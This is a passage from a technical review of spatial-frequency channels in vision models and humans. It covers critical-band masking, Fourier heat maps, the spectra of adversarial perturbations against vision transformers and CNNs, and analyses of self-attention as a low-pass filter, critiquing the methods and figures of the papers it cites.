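The bandwidth is the full width of the curve at half its height, in octaves because neighbouring bands are an octave apart. For example, a fitted width of 0.425 gives a bandwidth of 2 × 0.425 × 1.177, or 1 octave. A midpoint of 4 gives a centre of 1.75 × 16, or 28 cycles per image. At half height, this channel would run from about 20 to 40 cycles per image.

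The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred on 39.6 cycles per image, so it ran from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that people recognise objects in photographs through the same narrow channel they use for letters and striped gratings.

The human data only weakly support a bandwidth of exactly one octave. The supplement to *Spatial frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* lists the human fit as a height of 4.00, a midpoint of 4.50 and a width of 0.42. This curve is at level 2 in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles and practically zero in the other five. Since thresholds came only in whole levels, the averaged human data almost certainly had these same values, meaning that noise of 0.08 reduced people's accuracy to 50% in two bands and no noise did so in the others. Many bell curves fit those points, and one with twice the height and a bandwidth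 of 0.7 octaves fits them equally well. The human peak sensitivity of 1.00 is no more certain, because the peak falls between two bands, where there was no measurement.

Fitting each volunteer separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) put the width of the behavioural channel at 1.5 octaves. The location of the human channel seems secure, but its width could be anywhere from about one octave to two.

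### Transformers and CNNs compared

Subramanian and colleagues described the network channels as roughly 2 to 4 times as wide as the human one. Noise at 7 or 112 cycles per image, which hardly affected people, often made networks fail. Most of the network channels fitted in the supplement are between 3 and 5 octaves wide, at least twice the width of the human channel even if that is 1.5 octaves.

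The paper reports that ViT-B has the narrowest bandwidth of the networks, at 2.30 octaves, but the supplement's fit for ViT-B/16 gives 3.5 octaves. The only network near 2.30 is EfficientNet-L2, a very large CNN trained with Noisy Student, a method that adds a huge set of unlabelled photographs to the labelled ones. The paper's text probably attached the number to the wrong network. The table gives the channel properties calculated from the supplement's fits, with the standard error of each bandwidth.

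| Observer | Type | Centre (cycles per image) | Bandwidth (octaves) | Peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (averaged) | – | 39.6 | 1.0 ± 0.05 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | CNN | 32 | 2.3 ± 0.4 | 0.70 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 33 | 3.0 ± 0.3 | 0.58 |
| RegNetY-128GF | CNN | 33 | 3.0 ± 0.3 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 34 | 3.5 ± 0.7 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 39 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 0.57 |
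| ResNet-50 | CNN | 39 | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 0.71 |
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 36 | 4.2 ± 0.7 | 0.53 |
| DPN-107 | CNN | 36 | 4.2 ± 0.7 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 38 | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 1.08 |

These results don't separate transformers from CNNs. ViT-B's channel is half an octave narrower than ResNet-50's, but the standard errors are larger than the difference. ViT-L has exactly the same fit as RegNetY-128GF, and ViT-S the same as DPN-107. The measurement is coarse enough that two networks can have the same seven whole-number levels, which gives them the same curve. Size seems to matter more than type, since the channel narrows from ViT-S to ViT-L and from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152.

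ViT-B has the lowest peak sensitivity of all the networks, which means it tolerates noise of about 0.05 in its worst band, compared with 0.03 for ResNet-50. But the other two transformers are close to ResNet-152, so this seems specific to ViT-B.

The measured width of the bands can also change a good deal with the procedure. Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026), in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, ran critical band masking on 18 networks, one from each family in a standard software library, with all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The networks' bands averaged around two octaves wide.

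### Input normalisation and the 50% threshold

Before an image enters a network, software normally subtracts the average pixel value of the training images and divides by the standard deviation. All 76 networks got more than half of the noise-free images right with this step, but only 20 did when Subramanian and colleagues left it out.

Normalisation rescales the image and the noise together, so it preserves the ratio between them, but it affects whether the network receives numbers in the range it was trained on. ImageNet's standard deviation is roughly 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so leaving out the division makes an image already at 20% contrast more than four times fainter than it should be. A network that fails on the clean image has accuracy below 50% at every noise strength in every band, so its thresholds would make all frequencies look equally critical when the real problem is faint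 input.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) ran into this problem in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, using all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 classes. On this harder task, many networks scored below 50% before any noise was added, and the fitting procedure then returned a bandwidth of 11,295 octaves.

To correct for this, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the noise-free, low-contrast images, so that every network started at 100%. The original ResNet-50 then had a bandwidth of 5.7 octaves, while the same architecture trained with newer recipes had 3.7 to 4.7. Training alone can therefore change the bandwidth by more than the difference between ViT-B and ResNet-50. They also plotted results for several ViT-B/16s trained only on ImageNet, but did not list the values.

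Starting accuracy affects the 50% method in milder cases too. A network that begins at 90% has much further to fall than one that begins at 55%, so it will seem less sensitive even if noise lowers both accuracies by the same number of points. Subramanian and colleagues tried the same correction on some of their networks and reported very similar channels, but they didn't use it for the main results.

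### Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also compared the channels with two known differences between people and networks. One is shape bias, which researchers measure with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always answer "cat". Networks with narrower channels were more likely to do the same. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variance in shape bias, and the three channel properties together accounted for 51%.

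However, the most shape-biased networks were vision transformers and scaled-up CNNs such as Noisy Student. These models tend to be larger than a standard ResNet and trained on far more images. Either difference might produce both a narrow channel and a preference for shape, and the correlation can't rule this out.

The other difference is adversarial robustness, or accuracy on adversarial examples. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the three properties accounted for 66% of the variance, and networks with wider and more sensitive channels tended to be more robust. But the paper describes only ten such networks, and the supplement has fits for only six. Three unrelated predictors would account for 33% of the variance on average in a sample of ten and 60% in a sample of six. Bandwidth and peak sensitivity were each significant on their own, which is better evidence, but the correlation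 with bandwidth disappeared under a weaker and more commonly used attack. The paper suggests that the weaker attack barely distinguished between the networks.

The paper also reports that adversarial training widens the channel. In the supplement's fits, the bandwidth is 4.5 octaves without adversarial training, then 4.6, 3.9, 3.9, 4.9 and 6.4 as the training gets stronger, so the widening is clear only at the strongest level. Gavrikov and Keuper also found widening, from 5.7 octaves to 7.9. In both studies the top of the channel was already beyond the highest frequency tested, and the visible growth was at the low end. This agrees with earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable to low-frequency noise.

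Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's channel toward the human one might make it more robust, even though their own adversarially trained networks showed the opposite pattern. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on CNNs. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen frequency band, so that only that band still showed the object. Steering networks toward the human channel, 28 to 56 cycles per image, made them less robust to adversarial attack, and more steering reduced their robustness further. Steering toward low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best.

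This tested which band a network prefers, not how wide its noise channel is. Shao and colleagues judged preference from the spectrum of optimised perturbations, which is a separate measure. Still, the same study had first found that, in a group of CNNs, reliance on the human channel correlated with robustness at 0.98. That correlation did not predict what happened when they changed the reliance directly.

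### Fourier heat maps

Band-limited noise contains many waves at once. A Fourier heat map tests them one at a time. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, defined the altered image as

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single striped wave scaled to unit length, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1, which swaps the light and dark stripes. They added each wave to every validation image and coloured the point $(i,j)$ of the centred spectrum by the resulting error rate, producing a map with low frequencies in the middle. On ImageNet they used a strength of 15.7, or about 7% of the brightness range per pixel. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) had used similar maps and found hundreds of waves that could fool CNNs largely regardless of the image, while changing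 single pixels almost never fooled them.

A normally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random pixel noise to the training images made it much more resistant at high frequencies and somewhat less resistant at the lowest ones, so the maps depend heavily on training. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) used a gradient-based measure and similarly found that sensitivity varied with the dataset, training method and architecture.

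For transformers, the maps seem to disagree until one looks at the training data. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found that ViT-L/16 resisted most waves while a ResNet-50 failed at high frequencies. However, a large CNN called BiT resisted them too, and both ViT-L/16 and BiT had been pretrained on a larger dataset. The ViT-B of Bai and colleagues, which the higher-frequency waves easily disturbed, had trained on ImageNet alone. Pretraining explains these four results better than architecture does. (Park and Kim ran a further noise test on transformers as part of their case that self-attention is a low-pass filter.)

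### Noise sensitivity and the use of image content

A channel or a heat map shows which frequencies of noise disrupt a network, and these may not be the frequencies the network uses. Noise covers up the image content in its band, but it also adds a signal of its own, which can disrupt the network even if the network never used the original content.

For instance, adding the 56-cycle stripes from the aliasing example to a photograph shifts all of ViT-B/16's patch tokens by the same amount before the first layer. This shift could disrupt the later layers whether or not they use detail at 56 cycles.

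The strength of the noise relative to the image also changes from band to band. Subramanian and colleagues gave every octave the same noise power. With the exponent of 2.46 reported for ImageNet, the octave at 112 cycles has only about 15% of the power of the one at 1.75 cycles, so the same noise is nearly seven times as strong relative to the image content. The comparison would be fair if image power fell less steeply, exactly as 1/f², because every octave of the photograph would then have equal power. The imbalance is much larger in heat maps, which use single waves of equal strength. Even under the 1/f² law, an image has almost a thousand times as much power in a wave at 1 cycle as in one at 31 cycles.

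Gavrikov and Keuper measured the same networks' sensitivity to noise in each frequency band and their accuracy on filtered images, and the two measures gave different results about which frequencies matter. One of their adversarially trained ResNet-50s was most sensitive to noise at about 58 cycles per image. Its accuracy was practically zero on high-pass images, which kept the frequencies around 58 cycles. On low-pass images, which lacked nearly all of those frequencies, it kept 75% of its normal accuracy on average, compared with 63% for an ordinary ResNet-50. So although noise near 58 cycles did the most damage, image content there was not sufficient for this network to classify images, and for most images it wasn't necessary.

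Resistance to noise doesn't transfer reliably to other changes in the same band. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average power at each frequency as a simulated fog effect, and added it to training images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the simulated fog fell from 96% to 91% in light fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest. Because fog and fog noise match in power, the difference must lie in how the waves line up with each other and with the scene.

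The same caution applies to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found that blurring the test images made CLIP ViT-H/14's errors more like human ones, raising a measure of agreement from 0.28 to 0.37. They consider this consistent with the narrow human channel. But the best blur, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, leaves only about 2% of the amplitude at 39.6 cycles per image, the centre of that channel. If people relied mainly on those frequencies, removing them from the network's input should have made its errors less human. A difference in viewing time may partly explain the conflict, since the human data here came from images shown for a fifth of a second, whereas Subramanian's volunteers had unlimited time.

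Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues showed people photographs with band-limited noise and recorded activity along the brain's object-recognition pathway. In the pathway's later regions, noise alone produced a response across 5 octaves, but only noise within a range of about 2 octaves interfered with identifying the photograph from the brain activity. A network's units could likewise respond to a frequency band that has little effect on the network's final answer.

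Low sensitivity to noise in a band does not prove that a network ignores that band. Peiris and colleagues also tested ideal observers, which calculate the best possible decision from the available information. An ideal observer uses every informative frequency by definition, yet its measured sensitivity was greatest at the lowest frequencies and fell off roughly as 1/f. It can do without a high band because other bands help identify the same object. The networks' absolute efficiency was only about 0.00007, compared with 1 for the ideal observer, so they missed nearly all of the information that could have helped them cope with the noise.

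## Which frequencies carry adversarial perturbations against transformers

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image that makes a network fail and is usually invisible to people. The calculation follows the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The perturbation should therefore contain the patterns that the network's output responds to most, and its spectrum might show whether they are coarse or fine. Unlike random noise, which tests every network in the same way, a perturbation is fitted to one network and one photograph. Frequency here means image frequency, except in the discussion of a 2023 module that filters feature maps.

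### Filtered adversarial images from CIFAR-10

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several CNNs with the transformers ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe. Most of the images came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which was enough to reduce the accuracy of normally trained networks to 0%.

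Chen and colleagues passed clean and attacked images through low-pass filters with increasingly high cutoffs. Accuracy on the clean images rose with the cutoff. Accuracy on the attacked images rose as the objects became recognisable, then fell as the filter let through more of the perturbation. For the CNNs, this accuracy peaked at around 40% before falling to 0%.

At low cutoffs, the CNNs did almost equally well on clean and attacked images, while the transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points worse on the attacked ones. The transformers' accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues concluded that perturbations take effect mainly through low and middle frequencies in transformers, and through middle and high frequencies in CNNs. They reported the same contrast on two other datasets and with three other attack methods. The paper presents nearly all its results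 as curves and states only these few values.

The problem with this design is that the filter blurs the photograph as well as the perturbation. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* that a normally trained ResNet-18 classified only 17.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when a low-pass filter kept the central 8 × 8 coefficients, or roughly the frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. At that cutoff, a perturbation can lower the network's accuracy by at most 17.9 percentage points. In earlier filtering experiments, transformers often did better than CNNs on blurred images, so they have more accuracy to lose, which may partly explain their larger gap at low cutoffs.

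Adversarially trained CNNs fit the same explanation. Chen and colleagues found an early gap in these networks too, and Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 57.8% with the 8 × 8 filter.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test without this problem. They merged the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean copy, and vice versa. This keeps the whole photograph and adds only one band of the perturbation. The perturbation's middle and high frequencies did most of the damage in a normally trained ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies did in an adversarially trained one. The paper reports no merged-image test on a transformer, so its conclusion about transformers depends on the low-pass curves.

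### What enlarging a 32-pixel image does

The paper doesn't state whether the CIFAR images were enlarged for the transformers. They probably were enlarged to the usual 224 pixels, because at 32 pixels ViT-B/16 would have only four patches.

Chen and colleagues give their cutoffs as fractions of the spectrum's width, so enlarging an image changes which of its content falls below a given cutoff. A 32-pixel image holds at most 16 cycles along an axis. Enlarging it to 224 pixels extends the spectrum to 112 cycles but adds no detail. If the interpolation is smooth, nearly all the content, including the photograph's highest original frequencies, stays within the lowest seventh of the new range.

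If the transformers' images were filtered after enlargement, while the CNNs took 32-pixel images, a cutoff of 0.5 would mean 8 cycles per image for the CNNs and 56 for the transformers. The transformers' "low and middle" frequencies would then include every detail in the original photographs, which alone would shift their curves towards the low end. Filtering before enlargement would avoid this problem. Without knowing the order of these steps, one can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the architecture.

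### Filtering only the perturbation

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, had earlier reported that transformers are less vulnerable than CNNs to high-frequency perturbations. They used ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels and filtered only the perturbation before adding it to the unfiltered photograph.

Their filters used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the DFT that counts frequency in half-cycles. The low-pass filter kept a 32 × 32 block of coefficients, which covers frequencies up to about 16 cycles per image. The high-pass filter kept a 192 × 192 block. Its size suggests that it sits in the opposite corner of the spectrum, where frequencies are above about 16 cycles in both directions. Neither filter would then keep the roughly one quarter of coefficients that have a high frequency in one direction and a low frequency in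 the other.

The table gives accuracy when each pixel could change by at most 0.5% of the brightness range. The attacked results come from 1,000 images.

| Model | Clean | Low-frequency part added | High-frequency part added | Whole perturbation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 60.3% | 44.0% | 6.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 9.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | 84.0% | 80.4% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
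| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 62.4% | 19.5% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 77.9% | 14.4% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 62.7% | 7.4% | 1.2% |

(For MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt, the last column comes from the paper's separate results for unfiltered attacks. The corresponding entries beside the filtered results appear to belong to a different attack.)

ResNet-50 lost about 70 points to the high-frequency part and ViT-B/16 only 32, which supports the claim. But each lost about 15 points to the low-frequency part, so ViT-B/16 was no more vulnerable to low frequencies than ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 also lost about twice as much to the high-frequency part as to the low-frequency part, so it would be wrong to describe perturbations against it on ImageNet as mainly low-frequency, at least with the boundary at 16 cycles. A different boundary might change that balance, because the high band has 36 times as many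 coefficients as the low one. Comparing models on the same band is therefore safer than comparing bands within one model.

The boundary also makes this result hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 study. Both studies find that transformers are relatively less vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations, but they define high frequency differently. A 32-pixel image has no waves above 16 cycles along either axis, so almost everything that Chen and colleagues call high-frequency in a CIFAR image would count as low-frequency in the ImageNet experiment.

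Placing a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 made it vulnerable mainly to high-frequency perturbations, as CNNs are. The combined network lost only 4 points to low-frequency perturbations but 68 to high-frequency ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added stage learns local patterns such as edges and lines, which small perturbations easily disturb. The later layers were still a transformer, so early processing is a plausible source of the difference between ViTs and CNNs.

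Their visual evidence is weaker. They compared feature maps from the networks' first blocks and found fewer edges and lines in ViT-B/16 than in CNNs. To get maps of equal size, they fed the CNNs 224-pixel images and the transformers the same images at 1,792 pixels. Each 16-pixel patch therefore covered an area only 2 pixels wide and 2 pixels high in the 224-pixel image, a very different scale from the one the transformer had learned.

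Differences in training also complicate the comparison. The plain ViTs in the table were pretrained on 14 million images, while the CNNs were not. Shao and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because CNNs pretrained on even larger collections were no more robust. The training method did matter, however. Under a weaker unfiltered attack, ResNet-50 kept 28.2% accuracy, ViT-B/16 kept 48.9%, and a version of ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation kept 63.4%. This technique favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

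### How the attack shapes the spectrum

A perturbation's spectrum also depends on how the attack constructs it. Many attacks limit the change to each pixel and use only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. If the gradient is a smooth striped wave, taking its sign gives stripes with hard edges. About 19% of their power is at higher odd multiples of the original frequency, as with the dark and light bars described earlier. The perturbation would therefore contain some high frequencies even if the network responded only to the original low one.

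Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) noted this leakage in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They repeated their measurements with a limit on the perturbation's total size, which doesn't require the sign step, and saw no marked change in the pattern across datasets, so the leakage, though real, didn't determine their main result.

Whether a perturbation counts as high-frequency also depends on the baseline. Bai and colleagues compared perturbations with natural images, which have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, so even a perturbation with a flat spectrum would count as high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against a normally trained network were spread evenly across frequencies. Chen and colleagues plotted the amplitude of attacked images relative to clean ones and found the difference concentrated at high frequencies, but dividing by the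 clean images' amplitude exaggerates high frequencies in the same way.

Changing the form of the perturbation can reverse which architecture looks weaker. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) compared perturbations to pixels with perturbations to the amplitudes or phases of an image's frequency components. The ResNets were most vulnerable to pixel changes, whereas the ViTs and Swin-B were most vulnerable to phase changes. DeiT-S, which had learned from a CNN teacher, behaved like the ResNets, but a version trained without the teacher behaved like the other transformers. These rankings held for the stronger perturbations but not for very small ones.

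Shifting a wave's phase by a given angle changes the pixels in proportion to the wave's amplitude. Natural images have their largest amplitudes at low frequencies, so phase perturbations favour low frequencies. The network must also affect the spectrum, since the resulting changes were mainly low-frequency for the transformers but mainly high-frequency for ResNet-50.

The search for a perturbation can also miss a network's greatest weakness. Against ResNet-50, phase changes restricted to the highest frequencies worked better than unrestricted ones. The unrestricted search could in principle have found the same changes, so it must have stopped short of the best solution. The spectrum of the perturbation it found therefore depends partly on the path the search took.

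An unrestricted attack uses whichever frequencies fool the network most easily, so its spectrum gives little information about whether the network is also vulnerable in other bands. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted perturbations on models that answer questions about images. All three were highly effective, and the low-frequency version succeeded 79% of the time.

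### How training and data shape the spectrum

The best evidence that perturbations reveal a network's frequency preferences comes from an experiment where the preference was known in advance. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on low-passed images, so it had to learn from low frequencies. Perturbations against it were much more concentrated in the low band than those against a normally trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs, the spectra of perturbations against the low-pass network even showed the square outline of the training filter.

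Adversarial training also shifted the perturbations towards low frequencies. The same architecture therefore produced three different spectra depending on how it was trained, so differences in training between models can confound these comparisons, as they do in the filtering experiments.

The low-pass experiment also weakens the argument that transformers are robust because they learn fewer high-frequency features. The low-pass ResNet-18 scored 92.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.05% under attack, so relying on low frequencies did not make it robust. However, this attack allowed pixel changes about six times as large as those in the table above. In the ImageNet study, even ViT-B/16 kept only 0.9% accuracy when the allowed changes were less than a third as large as in this attack.

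The dataset also has a large effect. Maiya and colleagues found that perturbations against normally trained CNNs were concentrated in high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but in low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. The ImageNet result for CNNs is close to the pattern that Chen and colleagues attribute to transformers. Maiya and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained networks on shrunken versions of the larger images, which suggests that image size alone isn't the cause.

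Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that resolution doesn't explain everything. When they filtered perturbations against ResNet-18 and added them to intact images, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 32-pixel images, so something else must cause the difference, such as image content or CIFAR-100's larger number of classes.

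Low-frequency perturbations were also more damaging than high-frequency ones on Tiny ImageNet, although Chen and colleagues reported their usual CNN pattern there. Blurring may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored only 18.4% on clean Tiny ImageNet images after a filter removed the upper half of the frequency range, so a test that blurs the photograph would hide most of the model's weakness to low-frequency perturbations.

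*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that the spectrum for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet was less concentrated at high frequencies than the spectrum for a normally trained CIFAR-10 model. It also had more prominent middle frequencies than the spectrum for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16. The study scaled each spectrum separately to run from 0 to 1, so it compares their shapes but not the strength of the networks' responses.

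### Adding a low-frequency preference to a CNN

If reliance on low frequencies helped make transformers robust, building the same preference into a CNN might help too. Bu, Huang and Cui tried this in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), using a module that filters a CNN's feature maps. Frequency here means variation across the feature map, the CNN counterpart of token-grid frequency. The module splits each map into low- and high-frequency parts, multiplies the low part by a weight $\alpha$ and the high part by $1-\alpha$, and adds the results. The network learns values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 during adversarial training.

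The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a strong combination of attacks from 47.4% to 49.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.9%. In a larger CNN, accuracy under attack rose from 51.4% to 51.9%. The learned weights favoured low frequencies more strongly in later layers.

Bu and colleagues also tried fixed weights. At $\alpha=0.5$, the low- and high-frequency parts have equal weight, so the module halves the feature map and has no frequency preference. This version scored 53.9% under one attack, compared with 54.8% for the learned weights and 54.2% when the module discarded the high-frequency part. Preferring low frequencies therefore added less than one percentage point. All of these networks were CNNs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same preference contributes to the robustness of transformers.

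## Whether self-attention is a low-pass filter

Researchers often describe self-attention as a low-pass filter, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this is why ViT-B does poorly on high-pass images. The evidence for the low-pass description comes mainly from two 2022 papers, one experimental and one mathematical. Both concern frequency across the token grid, meaning how a feature varies from patch to patch, whereas Bai and colleagues filtered the pixels.

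### Attention and MLP blocks, layer by layer

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Ti, from scratch on ImageNet. They trained both for 300 epochs with the same optimiser and DeiT's strong augmentations, including RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. This shared recipe removes training differences, which confound most of the comparisons described so far. But the recipe was designed for transformers, so the ResNet may have performed below its best.

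Park and Kim applied the Fourier transform to each layer's feature maps for the whole test set and averaged the amplitudes over the channels. They summarised each spectrum as the log amplitude at the highest frequency minus the log amplitude of the DC component. Because they read the spectrum along its diagonal, the highest frequency on a 14 × 14 token grid is a checkerboard, in which every patch differs from its four nearest neighbours.

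In ViT-Ti, this number fell at almost every attention block and rose at the MLP blocks. It also rose through the ResNet, which consists mostly of convolutions. PiT and Swin, two transformers that shrink their token grids in stages, generally followed the same pattern as ViT-Ti. Park and Kim concluded that attention is a low-pass filter, that convolution is a high-pass filter, and that the MLP blocks in a transformer act like convolutions.

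"High-pass filter" is a loose description of an MLP block. It processes each token separately, so it has no access to the variation between tokens and can't select one frequency over another. Its nonlinear function can still create high frequencies. For example, if a channel varies across the grid as a sine wave of 3 cycles, squaring every value gives a constant plus a wave of 6 cycles.

Attention in the earliest layers was an exception and raised the high-frequency amplitude. Park and Kim say that it behaves like convolution there, and take this as support for hybrid networks that start with convolutions. They don't explain how a weighted average could sharpen a feature map. The value matrix may reverse the sign of the average. The residual connection would then add this negative average to the original token, so the block would subtract a blurred copy of the map from the map itself, much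 as photo-editing software does to sharpen edges.

Since the summary number is relative to the DC component, it can fall either because the checkerboard gets weaker or because the mean gets stronger. Park and Kim also computed the variance of the feature maps, which helps distinguish the two cases because it corresponds to the total power at all frequencies except DC. Attention blocks tended to reduce the variance and MLP blocks to increase it, but overall it tended to grow with depth, so the tokens in later layers differed more from each other in absolute terms.

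Park and Kim consider this smoothing an advantage. They compare it to averaging the predictions of several models, which usually makes the result more stable. To exploit it, they replaced some convolution blocks in a ResNet-50 with attention blocks, mostly at the ends of the network's stages. The resulting network, AlterNet, was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the CNNs they compared it with. This fits their account, but attention does more than blur, so the improvement may have another cause.

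### The step to "informative" frequencies

From the feature maps, Park and Kim infer that low-frequency signals are "informative" to attention and high-frequency signals to convolution. They support this with a noise test on the input images, where frequency means image frequency. The altered image is

$$x_{\text{noise}}=x_0+\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta)\odot M_f\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is random noise, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M_f$ keeps only the noise in one band. Each band covered a tenth of the range from zero to the highest frequency. ViT was more vulnerable to low-frequency noise and ResNet to high-frequency noise. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values. Park and Kim equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, and suggest that attention is biased towards shape and convolution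 towards texture. They state this without hedging in their conference slides.

The inference is flawed because a block can depend on a signal and still remove it. If all the tokens were identical (and so had no content above DC), every query would match every key equally well and attention could only take a plain average. A head needs differences between tokens to choose which ones to combine, so these differences are informative to attention even if the output is smoother than the input.

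The noise test doesn't close this gap, because its bands don't line up with token-grid frequencies. On a 224-pixel image, a tenth of the frequency range is about 11 cycles per image, while the token grid of a network with 16-pixel patches only goes up to 7. Noise in the lowest band covers that whole range, and noise in the higher bands aliases into it. After the patch embedding, both low- and high-frequency noise therefore vary across the token grid at every frequency it can represent, so smoothing over the grid gives no obvious reason for ViT to resist one better than the other. More likely, the patch embedding or some later layer responds weakly to fine patterns within a patch.

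The critical band experiments on 76 networks also showed no clear split between transformers and CNNs. Those networks were trained with many different recipes, which could have hidden a difference that appeared when Park and Kim matched the training. But Park and Kim tested few networks, and ViT-Ti is much smaller than ResNet-50. Their result is useful evidence about how these models respond to noise, but it provides little evidence about what attention does with token-grid frequencies.

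### Why repeated averaging leaves only the mean

Adding layers usually improves a network, but earlier work had found that a plain vision transformer with 32 layers did worse than one with 24. Researchers suspected oversmoothing, in which tokens become more alike with depth until they are nearly indistinguishable. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) set out to prove mathematically that attention causes oversmoothing.

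Let $z$ be the values of one channel at the $n$ tokens. Wang and colleagues split it into two parts. $\mathcal{DC}[z]$ is the mean, repeated at every token, and $\mathcal{HC}[z]$ is everything else. They call an operation $f$ a low-pass filter if repeating it makes the second part negligible next to the first:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|\mathcal{HC}[f^t(z)]\|}{\|\mathcal{DC}[f^t(z)]\|}=0$$

This definition is unusual because "high frequency" covers all variation between tokens, so a gradual change across the image counts as much as a checkerboard. The definition also concerns what happens when the operation is repeated indefinitely, and places no condition on a single pass.

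The theorem is that every softmax attention matrix $A$ is a low-pass filter in this sense. Softmax makes all the weights positive and each row sum to one, so every output is a weighted average of all the inputs. If the tokens all have the same value, averaging leaves them unchanged. If they differ, every new value falls strictly between the smallest and largest of the old ones, so the range shrinks with each pass. In the formal proof, the constant pattern is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue 1, because $A$ leaves it unchanged. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, all the other eigenvalues of a positive matrix like this one are smaller in magnitude, so repeated multiplication by $A$ shrinks everything except the constant pattern towards zero. The result holds for any queries and keys, because the proof uses only the two properties of softmax.

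This result can fail when the input has no component along the constant eigenvector, because both parts then shrink together and their ratio needn't go to zero. The published proof misses this case because one step subtracts the high-frequency part from the original input instead of the averaged input. Real feature maps would almost never meet this condition exactly, so the error matters little in practice.

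A real network has a different attention matrix in each layer. Wang and colleagues deal with this by showing that the product of several softmax matrices also has positive entries and rows that sum to one, so applying that same product repeatedly leaves only the mean. But a deeper network multiplies by new matrices instead of repeating the same product. Two tokens could give each other a weight of 0.2 in the first layer, 0.02 in the second, 0.002 in the third and so on. The difference between them would then be multiplied by 0.6, then 0.96, then 0.996, and about 57% of it would remain no matter how many layers followed. This can't happen if the scores that go into the softmax stay within fixed limits, as one would expect in practice, but the example shows that the theorem alone doesn't establish how fast the differences between tokens shrink.

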